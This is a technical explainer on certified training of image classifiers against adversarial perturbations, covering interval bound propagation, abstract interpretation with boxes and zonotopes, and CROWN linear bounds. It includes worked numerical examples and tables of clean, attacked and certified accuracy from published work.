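# Certified training of neural networks with CROWN and abstract interpretation: methods, certified accuracy and computational cost

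## What certified training is for

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can then prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them. Ordinary training offers very little protection against them. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) used ordinary training on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network misread 1.07% of the unaltered test images, and 81.68% when an attack could shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

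Wong and Kolter recount that attackers broke many early defences submitted to one leading machine-learning conference before the review period had ended. Certified training tries to avoid this contest between attackers and defenders by using a proof method during training. At every step, it computes a guaranteed limit on how badly the network can perform under any allowed change to the input, then adjusts the weights to lower that limit. Abstract interpretation and CROWN are two ways to compute the limit. Abstract interpretation, which comes from the analysis of computer programs, encloses all the values a layer can take in a simple shape, usually a box. CROWN bounds the network's outputs above and below with linear functions of its input.

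### The threat model and the margin

A classifier with $k$ classes is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into $k$ scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest one; $\theta$ stands for the weights. A threat model fixes which changes to $x$ count. Certified training mostly uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry, so that the allowed inputs form a box around $x$:

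$$\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The perturbation radius is $\epsilon$. At a radius of 2/255, every colour value of every pixel may change independently by up to two of its 255 brightness steps in either direction. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 such values. Even if we count only whole brightness steps, the box can hold $5^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{2147}$, which is too many to test individually.

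The box also leaves out many attacks. For example, Wong and Kolter mention that a norm bound does not cover rotating an image or wearing the specially made glasses that have fooled face recognition software.

For an input with correct class $y$, the margin over another class $i$ is the difference of their scores, $m_i(x') = f_\theta(x')_y - f_\theta(x')_i$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin stays positive over the whole box:

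$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{i \neq y} \; m_i(x') > 0.$$

### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

Training needs a quantity to minimise. Ordinary training uses the average of a loss $L$, normally cross-entropy, which falls as the correct class pulls ahead of the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the robust counterpart as a min-max problem:

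$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. Computing it exactly is as hard as verifying the network, which is too slow to repeat millions of times during training. Training methods therefore compute a lower or upper bound on it instead.

From below, the tool is an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts somewhere in the box, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every input value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the box if it has left, and repeats:

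$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \eta \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the box. Adversarial training trains the network on $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the point where the iteration ends. Since $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is only one point of the box, its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the box. How close it comes is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

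From above, the tool is a verification method, which supplies for each class $i$ a number $\underline{m}_i$ that the margin never falls below anywhere in the box. Cross-entropy turns these numbers into a bound on the loss, because it depends on the logits only through the margins:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, and each term of the sum grows as its margin shrinks. So if we replace every margin by something smaller, the loss can only go up. That holds at every point of the box, the worst one included, which gives

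$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x_{\mathrm{adv}})}\Big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

Wong and Kolter proved the right-hand inequality for any monotonic loss that is unchanged by such constant shifts. The original form of certified training minimises the right-hand side.

Suppose there are three classes, PGD finds a point with margins 0.5 and 2, and a verifier guarantees only that the margins stay above −0.2 and 1. The loss at the attack point is 0.55 and the certified loss is 0.95, so the true worst-case loss lies between them. The attack has failed because both margins are still positive, but robustness is unproven because one guaranteed margin is negative. A certified loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, would have proved robustness, because the exponentials of the negated margins would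 then sum to less than 1 and every margin would have to be positive.

The upper bound on the worst-case loss is loose for two reasons. First, the verifier usually underestimates the smallest margin over each class. Second, even exact minimum margins would give too high a loss, because the formula combines them as if a single input produced them all, and the input that minimizes the margin over one class need not minimize it over another.

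Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue for minimising an upper bound on the maximum loss in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing about the maximum, because PGD can fail to find a bad point that exists. Minimising an upper bound does limit the maximum, but the paper slightly overstates this when it says the maximum is "also minimized", since the maximum can stay below the bound without reaching its own minimum. If the bound is far above the true value, training may use the network's capacity to lower the bound and reduce clean accuracy as a result.

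### What the accuracy figures measure

Papers in this field report up to three percentages for a network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the answer correct over the whole box. The true robust accuracy, which is usually unknown, lies between the certified and empirical figures. In the MNIST experiment, Wong and Kolter also trained a network with their certified loss. Its error was 4.11% under the PGD attack and provably at most 5.82% under any attack within the box, so its worst-case error on those test images is known to within two percentage points.

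Empirical robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is designed to run without tuning by the evaluator. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. One cause of the inflated figures is that when a network's logits are very large, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD fails. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes no prediction, but it was enough to make the attack work again on one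 CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though a stronger attack could lower its figures too.

Certified accuracy can be computed only when the correct label is known. A new input in use has no label, so a verifier can only check whether the predicted class stays the same over the box. Wong and Kolter show that this check flags every adversarial example within the radius of an input that the network would have classified correctly, though it also raises some false alarms.

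### Complete and incomplete verification

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a verifier as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The paper adds that in practice one has to choose among soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Certification requires soundness, so the choice is between completeness and a reasonable running time.

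The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the usual activation function, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. If the input to every ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the box, the network is linear there and easy to analyse. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign splits the problem into two cases, so $n$ of them can produce $2^n$ cases. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Incomplete verifiers avoid the cases by enclosing each such ReLU in a simpler relaxation. They are fast, but the relaxation may allow behaviour that the network does not have, so they can fail to prove a true property. Complete verifiers mostly use branch and bound, which runs an incomplete verifier, splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeats on the parts. Given unlimited time, this settles every input, but Kaulen, Shavit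 and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard cases often remain unsolved with any reasonable amount of computation, even after years of improvements in verifier speed.

Most proofs are about the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, but the program that runs it uses floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can make its results differ slightly. Meng and colleagues surveyed 39 works on verification and found only a few that account for this rounding.

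Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks can also provide certificates. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of with certainty. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast their outputs can change, so a large enough margin at $x$ proves that no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. Both methods work best when the threat model limits the Euclidean length of the change, although some specially designed Lipschitz networks also do well in the $\ell_\infty$ setting.

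### A network that resists attack and proof alike

Research on certified training has settled on a few image benchmarks and radii:

| Benchmark | Images | Classes | Training / evaluation images | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 |
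| Downscaled ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | 1/255 |

The usual network is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations. It is small for an image recognition network because the verifier has to be able to analyze it after training.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on CNN7. Each "teacher" was trained only adversarially. Its "student" was trained with a loss that includes interval bounds, and also learned to imitate the teacher's internal features, a technique called distillation. Verifying the teachers took so much computation that the certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

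| Benchmark, radius | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy, first 500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
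| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| | student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstands AutoAttack on nearly three quarters of the test images, but the verifier could certify 6 of 500 images for it, compared with 322 for the student. The two networks have the same architecture, and their accuracy under attack differs by less than three points. An attack-based evaluation would therefore slightly favour the teacher, even though far fewer of its predictions can be certified.

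The teacher's 1.2% is the share of images that the verifier proved robust within De Palma's limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier first tried quick bounds and a PGD attack, then used branch and bound if neither gave an answer. The other 98.8% includes both images for which an attack succeeded and images for which the time ran out. For the teacher, around 70% of the images have neither a known attack nor a proof, and many of them may well be robust. For the student, this undecided share is about 6%.

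Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, had the same problem with their own five teachers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With 1,000 seconds per image, their verifier certified none of the first ten inputs for any teacher. Ten inputs are too few to distinguish a certified accuracy of 0% from one of a few per cent, but the result agrees with De Palma's on CIFAR-10.

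De Palma's Tiny ImageNet teacher is the exception, with a certified accuracy of 17.4%. It had a heavier penalty on large weights than the other teachers, which may have made it easier to verify. Estimates from a sample of 500 can be rough. In the same row, the student's certified accuracy appears to exceed its accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible on the same images. The sample estimate is too high, as the student's certified accuracy on the full evaluation set is 27.88%. On downscaled ImageNet the sample estimate is too low, at 5.6% compared with 13.96% on the full set.

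Training the students for certification lowers their clean accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the setting. The loss is three to seven points on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 12 on downscaled ImageNet, and 23 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the student misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images.

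## Abstract interpretation and interval bounds in training

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to prove facts about a computer program without running it on every input. An analyser starts with a simple shape that contains all the inputs of interest, then updates it after each instruction so that it contains every value the program could hold at that point. If the final shape contains no forbidden value, the program cannot produce one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces this style of proof back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small factorial program correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and then joining the lemmas.

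A neural network is an easy program to analyse with abstract interpretation because it has no real loops and nearly every step is arithmetic. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) introduced the first such analyser that could handle convolutional networks.

### Shapes, transformers and the final check

The analyser needs an abstract domain, meaning a family of shapes, and an abstract transformer for each type of layer. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the set of points inside a shape $a$. For a layer $f$, the transformer $f^\#$ turns a shape into another shape, and it is sound if the new shape contains every output the layer can produce from the old one:

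$$\{f(x) : x \in \gamma(a)\} \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)) \quad \text{for every shape } a.$$

A chain of sound transformers is also sound. The first transformer's output shape contains every value that can enter the second layer, the second transformer's output shape contains every value that layer can then produce, and so on to the network's output. We therefore need to prove only one inclusion per type of layer to establish soundness for any network built from those types.

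Gehr and colleagues wrote fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers as conditional affine maps. The ReLU on neuron $i$, for example, has one map for $x_i \ge 0$ and another for $x_i < 0$. The analyser splits the shape along the condition, applies the matching map to each piece, and encloses both results in a single new shape. Splitting and enclosing can both add points that no real input produces, so the shape tends to loosen from layer to layer.

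At the end, the analyser has a shape that contains all possible logit vectors. For each wrong class $i$, it checks whether the shape contains a point where logit $i$ is at least as high as the correct logit. If no such point exists for any wrong class, the network is robust on the whole input region. Otherwise, the analysis is inconclusive, so AI² is an incomplete verifier.

Gehr and colleagues used AI² to analyse convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI² took a few minutes, while Reluplex, a complete solver, took hours. The properties, tested on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, were fairly mild because the attacker could only brighten pixels that were already close to maximum brightness. In one image of an eight, the attacker could change 84 of the 784 pixels, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ threat model lets every pixel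 get brighter or darker.

### What a box leaves out

The choice of domain decides how much the analyser can prove. A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, where each noise term $e_j$ lies between −1 and 1:

$$v_i = c_i + \sum_j E_{ij}\, e_j.$$

Different neurons can share a noise term, which lets the zonotope capture how they vary together. Polyhedra, which allow arbitrary linear constraints, are more precise than zonotopes but much slower to compute with. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference in precision by enclosing four points in the plane. The box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five.

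A small network with two inputs, both in $[-1, 1]$, shows what this means for a robustness proof:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 3, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 1, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i),$$

$$p = h_1 - h_2, \qquad m = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p).$$

There are two classes, and $m$ is the margin of the correct one. The exact answer depends only on the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$, which runs from −2 to 2. Since $z_1$ is always positive, $h_1 = s + 3$. The other neuron gives $h_2 = 0$ up to $s = -1$ and $h_2 = s + 1$ after that. As $s$ increases, $p$ rises from 1 to 2 and then stays at 2, because the equal growth of $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancels. The smallest margin is 1, so the network is robust.

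With boxes, $z_1$ lies in $[1, 5]$ and $z_2$ in $[-1, 3]$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ lies in $[1, 5]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 3]$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ therefore lies in $[1 - 3,\ 5 - 0] = [-2, 5]$, and the lower bound on the margin is $3 - 5 = -2$, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

The intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are exact, since every value in them occurs for some input. The subtraction causes all the loss of precision. Reaching $p = 5$ requires $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 0$ at once, but $h_1$ is 5 only when both inputs are 1, and then $h_2$ is 3. The box does not represent how $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary together, so it includes a combination that never occurs.

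A zonotope keeps this link. Let $e_1 = x_1$ and $e_2 = x_2$. Then $z_1 = 3 + e_1 + e_2$ and $z_2 = 1 + e_1 + e_2$ with no loss at all, and the ReLU leaves $z_1$ unchanged. The neuron $z_2$ is an unstable ReLU, as its input can be negative or positive, so it needs a relaxation. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses an unstable ReLU with input range $[l, u]$ between two parallel lines:

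$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda (z - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

Here $\lambda = 3/4$, so $h_2$ lies between $0.75 z_2$ and $0.75 z_2 + 0.75$. The zonotope takes the line halfway between the two and adds a new noise term $e_3$ for the distance to either side:

$$h_2 = 0.75 z_2 + 0.375 + 0.375 e_3 = 1.125 + 0.75 e_1 + 0.75 e_2 + 0.375 e_3.$$

Subtracting this from $h_1 = 3 + e_1 + e_2$ cancels three quarters of the shared movement:

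$$p = 1.875 + 0.25 e_1 + 0.25 e_2 - 0.375 e_3 \in [1,\ 2.75].$$

The last ReLU changes nothing because $p$ is positive, so the margin is at least 0.25 and the network is provably robust. The remaining gap to the true minimum of 1 comes from the strip around the unstable ReLU.

With two classes, the certified loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ at the guaranteed margin:

| Method | Range of $p$ | Guaranteed margin | Loss |
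|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | [−2, 5] | −2 | 2.13 |
| Zonotope | [1, 2.75] | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Exact | [1, 2] | 1 | 0.31 |

Zonotopes are more precise than boxes but take more memory and computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, a zonotope starts with 3,072 noise terms, one per input value, and gains another at every unstable ReLU. Each neuron may need a coefficient for every term, whereas a box needs only two numbers per neuron. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ, which also accounts for floating-point rounding, reaches a verification accuracy of 97% at a radius of 0.1, with an average running time of 133 seconds. That is fast enough to check a finished network but too slow for training, which has to compute bounds for tens of thousands of images in every pass through the data.

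Hybrid zonotopes are a compromise. Each neuron $v$ has some shared noise terms $e_j$ and one private term $\beta_v$, also between −1 and 1, that no other neuron uses:

$$v = c_v + B_v \beta_v + \sum_j E_{vj}\, e_j.$$

The range of $v$ is its centre plus or minus $B_v + \sum_j |E_{vj}|$. With no shared terms, this is a box. Each shared term adds precision and computation. In the small network, we could store the strip's error of 0.375 as a private term of $h_2$ and still get a margin of 0.25, because no other neuron shares that error.

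### From a check to a training loss

AI² analyzes a network after training. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, moved the analysis into training with a system called DiffAI. An abstract transformer for a box or a zonotope consists of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, which training software can differentiate with respect to the weights except at isolated kinks like the one in the ReLU. DiffAI therefore computes the output shape for each training image, turns it into a loss, and updates the weights using the gradient of that loss.

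Following this gradient improves the bound but does not necessarily improve the network. In the small network, we can lower the constant of neuron $z_1$ from 3 to 2.5, or lower its weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5. Either change lowers the upper bound of $h_1$ from 5 to 4.5, raises the box's guaranteed margin from −2 to −1.5, and cuts the loss from 2.13 to 1.70. The gradient of the box bound has the same size for both. But the first change raises the true minimum margin from 1 to 1.5, while the second lowers it to 0.5, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ no longer move together and part of the cancellation disappears. Training with boxes can therefore reduce true robustness while making the bound tighter.

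### Interval bound propagation

The box domain became the standard choice after Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found a training recipe that made it work well. They call the method interval bound propagation, or IBP. Its convenient form stores the centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ of each neuron's interval. At the input, $\mu_0$ is the image and every entry of $r_0$ is $\epsilon$. An affine layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ gives

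$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius uses absolute values because, in the worst case, every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends:

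$$\underline{h} = \max(0,\ \mu - r), \qquad \overline{h} = \max(0,\ \mu + r).$$

The new centre is $(\overline{h} + \underline{h})/2$ and the new radius is $(\overline{h} - \underline{h})/2$. An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications in this form, compared with four if we track lower and upper bounds separately. Bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

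In the small network, the hidden layer has centre $(3, 1.5)$ and radius $(2, 1.5)$ after the ReLU. The difference $p$ has weights 1 and −1, so its centre is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. Its radius uses the absolute values of the weights, so the two radii add to $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$ and the cancellation between the hidden units is lost. The interval for $p$ is again $[-2, 5]$.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss in one place, the last layer. Suppose that layer computes the logits as $Wa + b$ from hidden values $a$ with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$. We could bound each logit separately and then subtract, but the margin over class $i$ is itself an affine function of $a$. We can merge the subtraction into the layer and bound the margin directly:

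$$\underline{m}_i = (W_y - W_i)\,\mu + b_y - b_i - |W_y - W_i|\, r.$$

Here $W_y$ and $W_i$ are the rows of $W$ for the correct class and for class $i$. Bounding the logits separately would subtract $(|W_y| + |W_i|)\,r$ instead, which is never smaller. For example, if the correct logit is $a + 1$ and the other is $a$, with $a$ in $[0, 2]$, separate bounds of $[1, 3]$ and $[0, 2]$ guarantee a margin of only −1, while the merged formula gives the exact margin of 1.

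### The training recipe

The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and the certified loss:

$$\kappa\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1 - \kappa) \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

Training starts with $\kappa = 1$, so only clean accuracy counts, and gradually lowers $\kappa$. Gowal and colleagues tried final values of 0 and 1/2 and kept the one that gave the better result. Both parts of the loss use cross-entropy, whereas DiffAI had used a hinge loss.

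The ramp-up of the radius is more important. The radius starts at zero, where the two losses are equal, and grows linearly to its final value. On MNIST, it stayed at zero for 2,000 training steps and grew for the next 10,000, out of 60,000. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero for 5,000 steps and grew for the next 50,000, out of 100,000. The final training radius can also exceed the one used for testing. On CIFAR-10 it was 10% larger, and the best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

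Without the ramp-up, no network got above 11.35% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, which is what a network scores if it answers "one" for every test image. Gowal and colleagues attribute the need for a schedule mainly to exploding bounds in larger networks. If each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, a typical scale at the start of training, each layer multiplies the radius by ten, ignoring the ReLUs, and six layers multiply it by a million. The certified loss then gives almost no useful information about the network. Starting from a tiny radius lets the weights adapt while the bounds are still informative. Later methods also address the problem through better initialisation and regularisation.

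The other two changes helped less, and mostly in small networks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, merging the last layer reduced the small network's certified error by 3.88 percentage points when the loss was softplus, a smooth version of the hinge loss. Replacing softplus with cross-entropy reduced the error by 4.42 points, and making both changes reduced it by 5.15. Larger networks gained less, which suggests they could adapt to the looser bound by themselves.

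### The results of 2018

Gowal and colleagues certified their networks with a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, limited to ten minutes per image. The exception was downscaled ImageNet, where they used only the interval bounds. The table shows accuracies, converted from their error rates. The last column gives the best earlier result they list for the same radius.

| Benchmark, radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Certified, intervals only (%) | Certified, complete verifier (%) | Earlier best certified (%) |
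|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.08 | 97.77 | 96.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.79 | 91.95 | 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 44.12 | 50.02 | 53.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 31.56 | 32.04 | 21.78 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 15.96 | 9.12 | 6.13 | – | – |

IBP's gains were largest at large radii, where certified accuracy rose by more than ten points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gain looks smaller when measured against another earlier method, which had reached 26.67% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. At 2/255, IBP had lower certified accuracy than a scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses tighter bounds.

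These results went against the common view that better certified accuracy requires tighter bounds. On the trained networks, interval bounds certified nearly as much accuracy as the complete verifier, with a difference of half a percentage point at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The exception was 2/255, where the complete verifier certified almost six points more. Training had adapted the networks to interval bounds, but it also made their first-layer filters very sparse. Gowal and colleagues read this as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network can represent, and they recommend larger networks to compensate.

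On downscaled ImageNet, a certified accuracy of 6.13% was the first result clearly above the 0.1% achieved by always predicting the same class. But the network classified only 16% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

### Abstract layers and deeper networks

All of these networks except the ImageNet one had at most 230,000 hidden units. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) extended DiffAI to much deeper architectures, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which have shortcut connections that carry values past some of the layers.

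The extension adds abstract layers, which affect the analysis but not how the network classifies an image. A correlation layer turns the private error terms of selected neurons in a hybrid zonotope into shared ones. This leaves the zonotope's shape unchanged but allows later layers to cancel those errors. A decorrelation layer does the reverse, folding shared terms into the private ones to save time. The designer can therefore use extra computation only where the added precision seems worthwhile. For very deep networks, whose bounds can overflow before they reach the output, another type of abstract layer adds a loss partway through the network that penalises overlap between the neurons' intervals.

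The second addition is a small language for training objectives. `Point` stands for the ordinary loss at the image, `Box` for the loss on interval bounds, `Sub` for a smaller region inside the allowed one, and `Mix` for a weighted sum of two losses. `Lin` changes a number gradually during training. The recipe of Gowal and colleagues can be written in one line as a `Mix` of `Point` and a `Box` whose size grows from zero to full while its weight grows from 0 to 0.5. Other objectives place smaller boxes at random points inside the region, or use an attack to choose the box's size, as do later methods that combine attacks and interval bounds.

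These objectives affected accuracy more than the abstract layers did. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, the IBP recipe ended at 10.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With randomly placed boxes, the network reached a certified accuracy of 20.5%. Adding abstract layers lowered this to 18.5%. On a smaller residual network, abstract layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% with one objective and lowered it from 19.6% to 19.2% with another. The ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used only one abstract layer, a correlation layer just before the last linear layer. This layer prevents the same loss of precision as Gowal and colleagues' merged margin does.

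Mirman and colleagues showed that provable training could run at this depth, but depth did not improve the results. They also trained ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 8/255:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, 3 ReLU layers | 4,852 | 42.6 | 24.9 |
| ConvLargeIBP, 6 ReLU layers | 229,576 | 46.2 | 27.2 |
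| ResNet-18 | 558,080 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 35.1 | 19.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | not comparable | 36.4 | 21.9 |

The smallest network in the table beat all three deep ones in both clean and certified accuracy. The comparison is not fully controlled because the training objectives differed and Mirman and colleagues verified the DenseNet with boxes only, which may understate its certified accuracy. The choice of verifier cannot explain the gap in clean accuracy, which does not depend on it. Mirman and colleagues suspect that the deep networks could be trained only because of their shortcuts, which let a network first learn to act as a much shallower one and then bring in the remaining layers only where they do not loosen the bounds too much.

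## How CROWN computes linear bounds

Zonotopes track the dependencies between neurons that share an input by carrying noise terms forward through the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It also tracks these dependencies, but works backward from the quantity we want to bound, usually a margin, rewriting it layer by layer until only a linear function of the input is left.

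### Two lines for each ReLU

Suppose we know that the input $z$ of a ReLU lies in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$ the output is $z$, and if $u \le 0$ the output is zero, so neither case needs a relaxation. CROWN encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and any sound line must lie on or above it. There is no single best lower line. With $\alpha = 1$ the line is exact for positive inputs but too low for negative ones, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is the other way round. Zhang and colleagues choose the line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. That area is

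$$\frac{\alpha\, l^2}{2} + \frac{(1 - \alpha)\, u^2}{2},$$

which changes linearly with $\alpha$, so the minimum is always at one end: $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. They call this the adaptive choice.

The lines that enclose the smallest area do not always give the best final bound. For an input range of $[-1, 3]$, the adaptive choice is $\alpha = 1$, so the lower line falls to −1. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the interval bound of zero is better for bounding this one output from below. CROWN can therefore be looser than IBP, and much looser on some networks. Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with IBP at a radius of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the test images, while CROWN certified only 34.74%. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021)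 traced the problem to the choice of lines and proved that CROWN is never looser than IBP if the lines are chosen suitably.

The same scheme works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the two lines. In the 2018 experiments, bounding a network with these activations took about 20% longer than bounding a ReLU network of the same size.

### The backward pass

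Let layer $k$ compute $z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ and $h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)})$, starting from an allowed input $h^{(0)} = x'$. The margin over a class is a linear function of the last hidden values, $m = a^\top h + c$, where $a$ is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. CROWN repeats two steps to find a lower bound on $m$.

1. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. If the coefficient $a_j$ is positive, the margin falls when $h_j$ falls, so the lower line gives a safe bound. If $a_j$ is negative, the upper line does:

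$$a_j h_j \;\ge\; \begin{cases} a_j\, \alpha_j z_j & \text{if } a_j \ge 0, \\[4pt] a_j\, \dfrac{u_j (z_j - l_j)}{u_j - l_j} & \text{if } a_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

2. The bound now has the form $a'^\top z + c'$. Substitute the affine layer $z = W h + b$, which gives $(a'^\top W)\, h + a'^\top b + c'$. This step loses nothing. The result is a linear function of the hidden values one layer earlier, and the procedure starts again.

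When the pass reaches the input, the bound is a linear function of $x'$, whose minimum over the box around the image $x$ has a closed form:

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \left( a^\top x' + c \right) = a^\top x + c - \epsilon\, \|a\|_1.$$

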